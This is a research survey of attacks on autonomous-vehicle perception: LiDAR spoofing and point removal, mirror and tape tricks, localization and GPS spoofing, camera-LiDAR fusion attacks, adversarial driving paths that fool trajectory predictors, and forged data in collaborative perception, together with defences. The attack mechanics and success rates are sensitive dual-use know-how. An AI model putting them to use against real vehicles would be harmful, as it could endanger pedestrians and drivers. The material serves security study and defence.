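About 60 false LiDAR points were enough to make a detector report a car directly in front of the sensor, although a real car at that distance returns roughly 2,000. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) traced this weakness to occlusion. Detectors have to recognise cars that are mostly hidden behind other cars and so return few points. The three detector designs they examined also accepted such a sparse pattern directly in front of the sensor, where nothing blocked the view.

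A rough calculation shows how implausible the pattern is. The number of laser points on an object falls with the square of its distance:

$$n(d) \approx n_0 \left(\frac{d_0}{d}\right)^2$$

If a fully visible car returns 2,000 LiDAR points at 6 metres, it returns about 60 at 35 metres. Sixty points are therefore normal for a distant or partly hidden car, but not for a fully visible car at 6 metres.

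Sun and colleagues used patterns from partly hidden cars to build an attack that needs no knowledge of the detector. In tests on recorded scans, it succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on all three detector designs with 60 false points. Of 20 patterns from the 2019 method that fooled a later version of Apollo's detector, none fooled either of the other two detectors.

Sun and colleagues based a defence on the same physical contradiction. Their CARLO program checks, among other things, whether the space inside a detected car is empty, as it must be if laser beams pass through it and hit something behind. CARLO cut the attacks' average success rate to 5.5 per cent. A redesigned detector called SVF, which makes more use of the scene as viewed from the sensor, cut it to 2.3 per cent. Sun and colleagues report that both defences also resisted adaptive attacks, but they assumed an adversary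 who could inject at most 200 points.

### Older and newer sensors

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) attacked a Velodyne VLP-16, the sensor used in nearly all previous experiments, and injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees of its field of view. Imitating a nearby car takes only about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so an adversary can draw the whole car and no longer has to exploit a flaw in the detector. The points landed within about 10 centimetres of their intended positions in a single scan, and the pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. Sato and colleagues warn that defences may fail if they rely on the adversary being unable to draw a realistic car. CARLO's check for empty space would probably become less reliable too, because a dense phantom also overwrites the echoes from behind it.

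The VLP-16 was unusually easy to attack. The study covered nine LiDAR models, and the table shows the injection results for seven of them. The last column gives the share of points in the affected sector that the attack replaced.

| Sensor (year) | Relevant feature | False points | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 (2016) | None | 6,523 | 98.5% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c (2017) | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 | 82.9% |
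| Ouster OS1-32 (2019) | Timing randomisation | 28 | 43.8% |
| Intel L515 (2019) | Timing randomisation | 321 | 0.1% |
| Livox Horizon (2020) | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | 79.9% |
| Hesai XT32 (2020) | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 2.1% |
| Robosense Helios (2021) | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 19.4% |

The researchers could draw a shape of their choice only on the VLP-16. On the VLP-32c, each false pulse creates two points at the same distance. The newer sensors have features that manufacturers added mainly to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other.

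Timing randomisation shifts each laser firing by a small, unpredictable amount, so an adversary who times false pulses to the expected firing misses by a random amount. If these timing errors have a spread of *σ*, the false points scatter in distance by *cσ*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. The protection therefore depends on how much the sensor varies its timing. A spread of 20 nanoseconds scatters the points of a phantom car over about 3 metres, while a spread of one nanosecond moves them by only 15 centimetres and leaves the car recognisable.

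With pulse fingerprinting, the sensor marks its own light. Two of the models the team later measured fire a pair of pulses with a varying interval between them and accept an echo only if it has the matching interval.

Randomisation prevents the attacker from choosing where the 19,182 false points appear on the Horizon, so he cannot use them to fake a car, but he can still use them to hide a real one. In this attack, which Sato and colleagues call high-frequency removal, he sends pulses faster than the sensor fires, so nearly every measurement in the targeted sector picks up a false pulse. He does not need to know the scan pattern. The attack removed more than 5,000 points from an area ten metres square, enough to hide five cars. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, the team recommended randomisation and fingerprinting for all future automated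 vehicles but knew of no effective defence against removal.

### A pedestrian hidden at 60 km/h

Until 2025, researchers had demonstrated these attacks only on sensors that were stationary or moving at no more than walking pace. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that keeps a laser aimed at an approaching LiDAR from up to 110 metres away. They tested it on a straight, closed road, where a car with a LiDAR on its roof approached a pedestrian at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed. The pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane for safety. The table compares the results at 60 km/h with the detector's ordinary performance.

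| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: detected without attack | Horizon: hidden by attack | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: hidden by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

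The attack worked well against the Livox Horizon, which randomises its timing. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector almost never found the pedestrian during the attack, though it always did otherwise. Higher speed did not weaken the attack.

The team puts the braking distance at 60 km/h at 20 metres, excluding reaction time. If a car needs a distance *s_b* to stop from speed *v*₀ and has only *s* metres left when it starts to brake, it hits the obstacle at

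$$v = v_0\sqrt{1 - \frac{s}{s_b}}$$

Suppose the pedestrian becomes visible at exactly 20 metres, the LiDAR scans ten times a second and the tracker, like Apollo's, needs four detections. The car covers almost 7 metres while the tracker collects them, starts to brake with about 13 metres left and hits the pedestrian at roughly 35 km/h. The attack can therefore be dangerous even if it ends before impact.

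Results for the Hesai AT128, which uses pulse fingerprinting, are harder to interpret. Sato and colleagues report that at 60 km/h the attack hid the pedestrian 100 per cent of the time until he was 40 metres away. Between 20 and 30 metres it appears to have hidden him half the time, a decline the researchers attribute mainly to their device sometimes failing to pick up the LiDAR's light. The detector missed him about as often without any attack, so the experiment does not show that the attack had any effect in this range, which matters most for braking. Measuring the attack's effect at close range would require a better pedestrian detector.

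Fingerprinting made the adversary's task harder. In stationary tests, the older high-frequency attack removed at most about 20 per cent of the points from the AT128 and the XT32. The team then designed an adaptive attack that uses approximate knowledge of the scan to concentrate its pulses on the target. In a sector 20 degrees wide, this attack removed all of the AT128's points and 96 per cent of the XT32's. In a 60-degree sector, it removed 90 per cent and 38 per cent respectively. A longer code would be harder to match by chance, but the extra pulses would either expose people's eyes to more laser energy or, at the same total energy, shorten the sensor's range.

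The device also created phantoms at 60 km/h, but only on the older VLP-32c, which has neither protection. On that sensor, the false wall had about 1,000 points at 20 to 30 metres and about 250 at 50 to 60 metres.

The researchers also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect a mock car the size of an SUV and drove into it. According to Sato and colleagues' project page, this removal test used the VLP-32c LiDAR at 5 km/h, a speed chosen to avoid damaging the facilities. The study demonstrated removal at road speed, removal on fingerprinted sensors and a collision under software control, but no single test combined all three.

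A sensor might be able to detect a removal attack from the sudden noise in one sector, but it still could not detect what was there. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that the corrupted point cloud retains almost no trace of the scene, and proposes rebuilding the scene from the full light signal at the receiver, before the sensor reduces it to points. Without such a method, a cautious vehicle would have to treat the sector as unknown and slow down or stop.

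### Mirrors, interference and tape

A pulse code can verify that an echo comes from the sensor's own light, but it cannot verify the path the light took. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) mislead LiDAR with inexpensive mirrors instead of an attack laser. A mirror sends the sensor's beam off to one side, and the echo returns along the same bent path, still carrying the correct code. The sensor calculates position as if the path were straight, so it places a point somewhere behind the mirror. The surface that the mirror covers may return no echo. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes another way to bypass the code, using electromagnetic interference to disturb the sensor's internal circuits.

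Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes a "perspective-shift" attack in which an adversary with physical access to the vehicle places a particular kind of tape over its LiDAR or camera. Researchers from Munich presented the attack in August 2026. Laskov gives no success rates, but even a small optical shift could matter. If the tape bent every ray by one degree, an object 30 metres away would appear about half a metre to one side.

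An adversary must touch the sensor to apply the tape, which rules out attacking a passing car, but a parked robotaxi is easy to reach. Once the tape is in place, the adversary does not need to aim, time the attack or stay nearby, and the error persists wherever the vehicle goes. However, the tape is physical evidence, and an inspection or a comparison with a known landmark before each trip might reveal it. If only one sensor is taped, its persistent disagreement with the others would also be a warning.

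### When the car is wrong about its own position

Automated vehicles use LiDAR to locate themselves as well as to detect objects. A car that believes it is half a metre too far left steers half a metre to the right, even if it detects every object correctly. For a car of width *w* centred in a lane of width *W*, the room on each side is

$$m = \frac{W - w}{2}$$

A car 2.1 metres wide has 0.75 metres of space on each side in a 3.6-metre lane, and only 0.3 metres in a 2.7-metre lane. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same margins, 0.74 metres on highways and 0.29 metres on local roads.

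They attacked scan matching, which finds the car's position by shifting and turning the current LiDAR scan until it fits a map or earlier scans. Let *e_i* be the remaining mismatch at point *i*, and *J_i* the rate at which it changes as the estimated position and orientation change. Each correction step is then

$$\delta = -H^{-1}\sum_i J_i^{\top} e_i, \qquad H = \sum_i J_i^{\top} J_i$$

The matrix *H* measures how strongly the points constrain the estimate in each direction. When a car drives beside a long, plain wall, the points on it determine the car's distance from the wall but not its position along the road. If a single building corner supplies that information, the estimate along the road depends on the few points on that corner. Removing them makes *H* nearly impossible to invert in that direction, so small measurement errors produce large corrections.

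SLAMSpoof scores each place along a route by how strongly such critical points cluster within the sector one laser can reach. Open areas are the most vulnerable, while a street with buildings on all sides usually leaves enough points unaffected. In simulation, removal attacks caused a mean error of 14.1 metres when the laser was placed using this method, compared with 1.1 metres when it was placed at random.

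The researchers then drove a ground vehicle with a VLP-32c past a real spoofing device and ran three common localization programs. The table gives the average displacement of the estimated path.

| Localization program | Removal attack | Injection attack |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization, with a prior map | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

Even the smallest error is almost four times the highway margin. But the experiment favoured the adversary. The vehicle followed a known route and located itself by LiDAR alone, without satellite or motion sensors. The team also limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres to vary the difficulty along the course, which removed distant features that might have made the position estimate more stable. Robotaxis usually have more information for locating themselves, so the results apply more to LiDAR-only localization than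 to a typical robotaxi.

The follow-up *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to cities and indoor spaces, where features are plentiful, by coordinating the false points over time. It also offers a defence that compares the LiDAR estimate with readings from motion sensors, which a laser cannot influence. This exposes a sudden jump quickly, but motion sensors cannot replace LiDAR for long because a constant acceleration error *b* grows into a position error of *bt*²/2 after time *t*. An error of 0.05 metres per second squared becomes about 0.6 metres in five seconds. A slow false drift is harder to detect because it resembles the sensors' own error.

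### Satellite signals and FusionRipper

A satellite receiver also measures travel time, but the signal travels only one way, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds changes the measured distance to a satellite by 30 metres. Xu, Han and colleagues (2023) explain in *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* that GPS is vulnerable because its signals lack authentication. An adversary can transmit a stronger false signal that the receiver tracks instead of the real ones, and then control the position the receiver calculates.

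Most automated vehicles would not follow such a position blindly, because they combine it with LiDAR and motion data. In a simple fusion of two estimates, each counts in inverse proportion to its variance. If the LiDAR estimate has standard deviation *σ_L* and the satellite estimate *σ_G*, a false satellite offset *s* moves the combined position by

$$\Delta x = s\,\frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_G^2}$$

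Suppose a satellite position estimate has a claimed standard deviation of 0.5 metres and a false offset of 5 metres. When LiDAR is accurate to 0.05 metres, the car's estimated position shifts by 5 centimetres. When LiDAR is uncertain by a metre, as it might be on a featureless stretch of road, the estimate shifts by 4 metres.

FusionRipper, an attack that Junjie Shen and colleagues published in 2020, exploits this second situation. The attacker sends false satellite signals to a moving car but cannot choose when LiDAR will be weak, so must wait for a period when the fusion software gives those signals unusual weight. The attacker then rapidly increases the offset, and the software may begin to reject the correct LiDAR position as the outlier. In recorded drives and simulation, the attack could push the car off the road or into the oncoming lane. Checking the car's lateral position against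 camera-detected lane lines would make the attack harder when the markings are visible.

### Fusion as a defence against adversaries

Object detection raises the same question of which sensor to believe. According to *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), fusion's core assumption is that at least one sensor will usually provide reliable information. Even when this holds, the vehicle still has to determine which sensor is reliable. If it accepts any object that either the camera or LiDAR reports, an adversary must fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to create a phantom. If it requires both sensors to agree, phantoms become harder to create and real objects become easier to hide. Practical systems face the same trade-off, although they weigh confidence scores instead of following either rule strictly.

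Fusion does stop simple LiDAR phantoms. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that a phantom with no counterpart in the camera image could be filtered out. They then placed the false points in line with a real car. A camera records direction much better than distance: a point at sideways offset *X* and depth *Z* appears at image position

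$$u = \frac{FX}{Z}$$

where *F* is the focal length, and a point at *kX* and *kZ* appears at exactly the same place. The real car in the image therefore seems to confirm a phantom at a different distance. All eight perception algorithms in the study were vulnerable to this "frustum attack", named after the wedge of space that a box in the image covers. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the attack went undetected by CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher, another consistency check.

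Comparing apparent sizes would limit the attack but not prevent it. Suppose the vehicle requires a 50 per cent overlap between the camera box and the projected LiDAR box, and the phantom is as large as the real car. At *k* times the real distance, the phantom's box has 1/*k*² times the area of the real car's box, so *k* can range from 0.71 to 1.41. A car 30 metres away could appear anywhere from 21 to 42 metres away, enough to cause unnecessary braking or delay necessary braking.

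An adversary can also attack two sensors at once. Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that combined infrared light with LiDAR spoofing, and concluded that attackers can exploit the redundancy that sensor fusion adds.

In 2021 Yulong Cao and colleagues achieved a similar effect with a single object and no transmitted signal. They computed altered shapes for ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, so that the camera and LiDAR networks would both fail to detect them. This works because a change in shape alters both the image and the pattern of laser echoes. If each sensor independently missed an object 10 per cent of the time, both would miss it 1 per cent of the time. If the shape causes both errors, the joint rate can reach 10 per cent, and an adversary designs the shape to push it much higher. Pulse coding cannot help because every echo is genuine. The attack needed white-box knowledge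 of both networks, so keeping the models secret offers some protection, but only weak protection if the shapes also work against similar models.

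## A nearby driver who misleads the vehicle's predictions

An automated vehicle can detect every car around it correctly and still brake unnecessarily, because its plan depends on where it predicts those cars will be in a few seconds. A nearby driver can influence that prediction by how he drives.

### How a small drift becomes a predicted collision

The simplest predictor assumes that a car will keep its present velocity. If the tracker records the car's sideways position *y* every Δ*t* seconds, the forecast for a time *T* ahead is

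$$\hat{y}(t+T) = y(t) + \frac{T}{\Delta t}\,\big[\,y(t) - y(t-\Delta t)\,\big]$$

Suppose a car in the next lane has its wheels on the lane line and drifts towards the automated vehicle at 0.3 metres per second. Extending that drift over five seconds puts the car's predicted position 1.5 metres into the automated vehicle's lane. An automated vehicle 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has only 0.9 metres of space on that side, so the predicted positions overlap and the planner brakes. But the other driver may straighten up after one second, having moved 30 centimetres.

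A small change in the nearby car's latest position causes a larger change in its forecast position. With a position every half second and a forecast five seconds ahead, *T*/Δ*t* is ten, and a shift of 15 centimetres in the latest position moves the end of the forecast by 1.65 metres.

Neural predictors also use earlier positions, the movements of other road users and sometimes a map. They learn from recorded traffic which slight movements tend to come before a turn or a lane change. An adversary can make those movements without then turning or changing lanes.

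### A path computed to be misread

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, worked out how to choose such movements. Their adversary controls one car near the automated vehicle. The method starts from an ordinary recorded path and shifts its positions slightly to maximise the error in the forecast. To produce an error in a particular direction, it maximises

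$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - s_i)\cdot r_i$$

where *p_i* is the predicted position at future step *i*, *s_i* the actual position and *r_i* an arrow of length one pointing left, right, forwards or backwards. A large leftward error makes a car that is going straight appear to be changing lanes. Other versions of the attack maximise the average distance between the predicted and actual positions, or the distance at the last step.

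Two limits keep the path close to ordinary driving. No position may shift more than one metre from the original, which keeps a 1.7-metre-wide car inside a 3.7-metre lane if it started in the middle. Speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes must stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset. If a path breaks either limit, the program scales the shifts down until the path meets both.

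Zhang and colleagues tested three predictors (FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++) on 100 scenes from each of three datasets. Apolloscape and nuScenes were recorded in cities, and NGSIM on highways. The white-box attack raised the average error by 167 per cent and the error at the last step by 150 per cent. In 62.2 per cent of attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, or half a lane, which the researchers consider enough to change the vehicle's decisions in most cases. A black-box version, which requires only the predictors' forecasts, performed about as well on Apolloscape. The table shows how the white-box results on that dataset depend on the size of the shifts and how long the deception has to last.

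| Attack on Apolloscape | Rise in average error | Average sideways deviation | Deviations above 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, shifts up to 1 m | 239% | 2.49 m | 53.6% |
| One forecast, shifts up to 0.2 m | 86% | 1.31 m | 27% |
| Every forecast for 3 seconds, shifts up to 1 m | 142% | 0.95 m | 22% |

The researchers then examined how a planner would respond to these errors. In one scene, another car drives straight ahead beside the automated vehicle. Shifts of at most half a metre over three seconds raise the leftward error from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and the car's predicted path crosses the automated vehicle's. Under the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, the vehicle would try to stop behind the crossing point by braking at 12 m/s². This figure is calculated rather than measured, and ordinary tyres rarely achieve more than about 10 m/s² on a dry road. Even so, a hard stop in moving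 traffic risks a collision from behind.

The same method can hide a manoeuvre. In another scene, a car actually moves into the automated vehicle's lane, but its altered path makes the predictor forecast that it will go straight. The automated vehicle recognises the lane change 2.5 seconds later than it otherwise would, and at 30 mph it travels more than 30 metres in that time.

Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the false lane change against Apollo 6.0 in a driving simulator, and the vehicle braked. This shows that the prediction error can affect how a complete driving system behaves, but the result comes from a single scenario. It may not carry over to well-marked streets, because Apollo uses its neural predictor only on roads without clear lane markings.

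### Smoothing the observed path

Adversarial paths tend to change acceleration often, which is rare in normal driving. One mitigation smooths the path by replacing each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Another adds random shifts to the training data so that the predictor relies less on exact positions. Using both during training reduced the error under attack by 26 per cent but raised the error in normal traffic by 11 per cent. It cut the braking demand in the false lane change from 12 to 6 m/s² but did not help with the hidden lane change, because that path was already smooth. These results are more convincing than those for the road-sign defences because the attacks were adaptive.

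Alternatively, the vehicle can smooth only the paths that a detector flags as suspicious. The better of two detectors, which measures how much the acceleration varies, caught 88 per cent of adversarial paths but flagged 27 per cent of normal ones. If one nearby car in 10,000 were adversarial, this detector would raise about 3,000 false alarms for every correct one. It could therefore trigger a mild response like smoothing, but not an emergency stop.

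### Paths that a real car can follow

A path can satisfy limits on its recorded positions and still be impossible to drive. Software usually estimates acceleration from three successive positions:

$$a \approx \frac{p(t+\Delta t) - 2p(t) + p(t-\Delta t)}{\Delta t^2}$$

Moving the middle position by 20 centimetres changes this estimate by 1.6 m/s² if the positions are half a second apart, and by 40 m/s² if they are a tenth of a second apart. Positions far apart in time therefore give little information about how the car must move between them.

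Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, avoided this problem by changing the car's controls instead of its positions. They first reconstruct a dense, drivable path through the recorded points. They then adjust acceleration *a* and curvature *κ* (how sharply the car turns) at each step, and a simple vehicle model calculates the resulting speed *v*, heading *θ* and position (*x*, *y*). With a dot for a rate of change, the model is

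$$\dot{v} = a, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \kappa v, \qquad \dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta$$

and the program applies it in short time steps. Every operation in this model is differentiable, so the optimiser can calculate how a small change in steering or acceleration would affect the forecast. Penalties keep the path within the car's abilities, near the original path and away from other road users.

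Cao and colleagues tested the attack on two predictors, AgentFormer and Trajectron++, in 150 nuScenes scenes. They report that it raised standard prediction errors by more than 50 per cent, and errors weighted by their importance to the vehicle's own plan by more than 37 per cent. When AgentFormer used a map, its average error rose from 1.83 to 3.39 metres. Zhang and colleagues' 2022 method produced paths of which between 9 and 14 per cent turned too sharply for a real car. When Cao and colleagues added realistic limits to that method, it raised AgentFormer's average error with a map only to 1.88 metres.

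Most of AdvDO's effect depended on changing the car's position and motion at the moment of the forecast. When the researchers required both to match the original, AgentFormer's error rose to 2.23 metres, an increase about a quarter as large as before. The tests compare the forecast with the path the car originally took, but a car that has changed its position and speed may no longer be able to take that path. In that case, some of the measured error may be a correct forecast of a different manoeuvre.

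In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) therefore constrained the future path as well. They altered 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator and measured how well Trajectron++ predicted the next 1.2 seconds. The table gives results for attacks that maximise the average error.

| What the attack may change | Average prediction error | Average acceleration |
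|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original path) | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions, without limits on dynamics | 4.05 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Positions, with limits from dataset statistics | 3.07 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Acceleration and steering | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration and steering, with the original turn preserved | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

No car can accelerate at 49 m/s², five times the acceleration due to gravity. This dataset has ten positions per second, which probably makes the older methods look worse than they would at two. Still, most of the added error disappeared once the path had to be drivable and lead to the same turn. What remained was about twice the normal error, over a very short forecast.

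Schumann and colleagues also designed an attack in which the adversary steers towards a real collision while the predictor continues to forecast a safe path. This is more serious than a false lane change because the vehicle may brake too late.

### Could someone do this on a road?

The adversary needs some way to find out how the predictor responds. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needs only a yes-or-no answer on whether a proposed path produces the desired error. It starts with a path that does and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only changes that still deceive the predictor. With 1,000 queries per scene, it produced false manoeuvres in 76 to 81 per cent of cases against predictors without a map and in 41 per cent against one with a map. A map helps because it gives the predictor information about the lanes that does not depend on the other driver's behaviour.

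An adversary cannot query a moving vehicle's predictor 1,000 times during a scene that lasts a few seconds, so it would need a copy of the predictor, or a similar model, on which to prepare the path. Paths do transfer between models, but unevenly. Zhang and colleagues found that paths computed on the other two predictors caused only about 16 per cent as much error on Trajectron++ as on the model for which they were designed. Knowing the exact movements of other traffic matters less, since the attack retained 95 per cent of its effect when the adversary had to forecast them.

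The adversary's car also has to follow the computed path, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could do the driving. A human would struggle to follow a path that depends on shifts of 20 centimetres at exact moments, because drivers ordinarily wander about that much within a lane. In *AdvDO*, five licensed drivers looked at 50 computed paths and on average judged only 2.2 of them to break traffic rules, but nobody tried to drive them, so the study does not show whether a human could. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested a real vehicle, but misled the predictor by placing objects that disturbed LiDAR detection, not by driving in a particular way.

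A driver who only wants to make the vehicle brake can do so more easily by swerving towards it, but a path computed to mislead the vehicle's predictions looks innocent on video afterwards.

Frequent replanning limits the harm from a brief false forecast. If the planner replans every *τ* seconds and brakes at rate *a* in response to one false forecast, the vehicle loses speed

$$\Delta v = a\tau$$

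before it can correct itself. At 6 m/s², that is 3 m/s if it replans every half second and 0.6 m/s if it replans ten times a second. To cause a full stop, the adversary has to make the next forecasts wrong too. A single path must then work for all of them, just as a single sticker must work for all camera views. The lane also limits how long the deception can last. A car with one metre of room can drift at 0.3 metres per second for just over three seconds before it must steer back, and steering back suggests the opposite manoeuvre.

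Cao and colleagues measured the benefit in simulation with two planners. One follows fixed rules and keeps to the centre of the lane. The other uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly chooses the best control inputs over a short time horizon.

| Outcome in 150 scenes | One 6-second plan | New plan every 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, rule-based planner | 26 | 12 |
| Collisions, MPC planner | 10 | 7 |
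| Off the road, MPC planner | 43 | 23 |

Replanning roughly halved most of these failures. It helps least against a hidden manoeuvre, because each new plan is based on another false forecast. The table has no results without an attack, so it does not show how many failures the attack caused. Other cars replayed their recorded movements, so a car behind the vehicle could not brake to avoid it, which may have added collisions.

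Cao and colleagues also retrained AgentFormer on adversarial paths. Under attack, its average error fell from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, which removed 54 per cent of the error the attack had added. But in normal traffic, the share of forecasts that missed the actual path by too much rose from 28.2 to 35.1 per cent, close to the retrained model's 36.4 per cent under attack. That is a large increase in everyday errors to accept for protection against a rare adversary. A planner that prepares for several possible paths might protect the vehicle better, since both Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues used only the most probable forecast from Trajectron++.

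### Artificial adversaries in simulation

Engineers also simulate hostile drivers to find a vehicle's weaknesses before it goes on the road. In these closed-loop tests, an optimiser or a trained driving agent controls one or more simulated cars, with the goal of making the tested vehicle fail. The failure need not come from a wrong prediction, because finding a late reaction or a poor plan is just as useful.

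An attacker's objective can include its own safety. In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) put an attacking car at the head of a line of cars on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The attack succeeds if two of the cars behind crash while the attacker keeps a safe distance from the car behind it. A program converts these conditions into a numerical score and searches for the sequence of throttle and brake inputs that maximises it. Such an attack can work because each car may react more strongly than the one ahead. If each brakes 20 per cent harder than the one ahead, the fifth follower brakes about 2.5 times as hard as the attacker.

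An adversary that is rewarded only for collisions soon learns a trivial solution, such as swerving in five metres ahead of the tested vehicle and stopping dead. Every vehicle fails that test, however good its software, so the result doesn't help engineers tell good designs from bad ones or find a fix. *SaFeR* (2026) reports this problem with another generator, ADV-BMT, which had the highest collision rate in its comparison but produced mostly unavoidable collisions.

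The test therefore needs a definition of "avoidable". In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a collision counts as avoidable if at any moment the vehicle had at least five metres of lateral space to move into, or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5\ \text{m}, \qquad a = 6.5\ \text{m/s}^2$$

At 30 mph this is about 15 metres. The rule is easy to calculate, but it favours the test because it allows no reaction time and, read literally, counts a collision as avoidable if the road was clear long before there was any sign of danger. *Teach-to-Crash* treats the measure as weak evidence.

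Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, use a stricter comparison. After a collision, they replay the adversary's exact path and replace the tested vehicle's responses with those of a model of a "careful and competent driver", a standard from UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. If *C* is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the result counts against the vehicle when

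$$C_{\text{tested}}\,(1 - C_{\text{reference}}) = 1$$

that is, when the tested vehicle crashes and the reference driver does not.

The CARS system first learns realistic driving from recorded traffic. Reinforcement learning then rewards the adversary for approaching the tested vehicle, closing in sideways and hitting it. At every step, a classifier scores the surrounding cars and can transfer the role of adversary to one that has become a greater threat. The table compares CARS with other generators on nuScenes. The last column gives the share of time steps in which the adversary exceeded limits on acceleration or its rate of change.

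| Generator | Collisions the reference driver would have avoided | Time steps with infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

Testers would therefore have learned little about the vehicle from more than nine in ten of STRIVE's collisions. Xiao and colleagues list no reward term for avoidability in CARS, so its high score seems to come from making the adversary approach gradually and realistically, which leaves a careful driver time to brake. The percentages are shares of the collisions each generator produced, not crash rates, and the tested planners were research models.

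The CARS figure also depends on the choice of reference driver. It was 79.7 and 97.1 per cent under two alternative models, and 73.8 per cent of the collisions were avoidable under all three. Without retraining, CARS scored 76.4 per cent on Chinese highways and 57.5 per cent at German roundabouts. The reference models can only brake, so a crash counts as unavoidable even if a driver could have steered around the other car. This probably explains part of the drop at roundabouts, where cars often approach from the side.

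Other generators give engineers more control over the encounter. *CCFM* (2026) lets the tester choose the type of collision by making the collision a constraint that each generated path must satisfy. It reports more safety-critical scenes than earlier methods in closed-loop tests. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a language model to propose a plausible threat from traffic rules and accident records. The method then adjusts the paths of background vehicles to reduce the tested vehicle's room and block its view. CARS controls only one adversary at a time and does not include pedestrians or cyclists. Tests with several adversaries would need a reference driver that can steer as well as brake, because swerving may be the only way to escape cars that close in together.

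## False data from other connected vehicles

In collaborative perception, vehicles and sometimes roadside units share sensor data so that each can detect objects behind obstructions or beyond its own range. For example, if a parked van hides a pedestrian from an approaching car, a car across the road that can see him can share its data, allowing the approaching car to brake before he steps out. A dishonest participant can also send false data that makes another vehicle perceive objects that don't exist, without aiming a laser at its sensors or driving near it.

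### What a sender can forge

Vehicles can share information at three stages of processing. In early fusion they send raw LiDAR points, which any receiver can add to its own, but this takes a lot of bandwidth. In intermediate fusion they send feature maps, the grids of numbers that a neural network computes from the points before detecting objects. In late fusion they send only a list of detected objects. This takes the least bandwidth but makes the results more uncertain, according to *CP-uniGuard* (2025). Most research concerns intermediate fusion, which keeps much of the accuracy while using moderate bandwidth.

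*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested what one vehicle could achieve by sending false data at each stage, using 300 simulated scenes for each goal. Each scene had three to five connected vehicles, with the target within 30 metres of the victim.

| What vehicles share | What the adversary alters | False car appears | Real car disappears |
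|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | Positions of LiDAR points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | Numbers around the target's position | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists | Entries in the list | 98.7% | 0.3% |

When vehicles share object lists, the adversary fakes a car by adding an entry. Deleting a real car's entry has almost no effect, because any honest vehicle that sees the car still lists it. Similarly, when vehicles share raw points, leaving the car out of the adversary's own data made it disappear in only 5 per cent of cases. The adversary therefore covers the real car with false points in the shape of an object that the detector does not recognise. When vehicles share feature maps, the adversary uses the detector's internals to calculate which numbers to change. This white-box knowledge is more plausible here than in most attacks, because every participant needs a copy of the model.

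The success rates for false cars are generous because any overlap between the detected box and the intended one counts as a success. The average overlap (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover) was 0.55 for raw points and 0.46 for feature maps.

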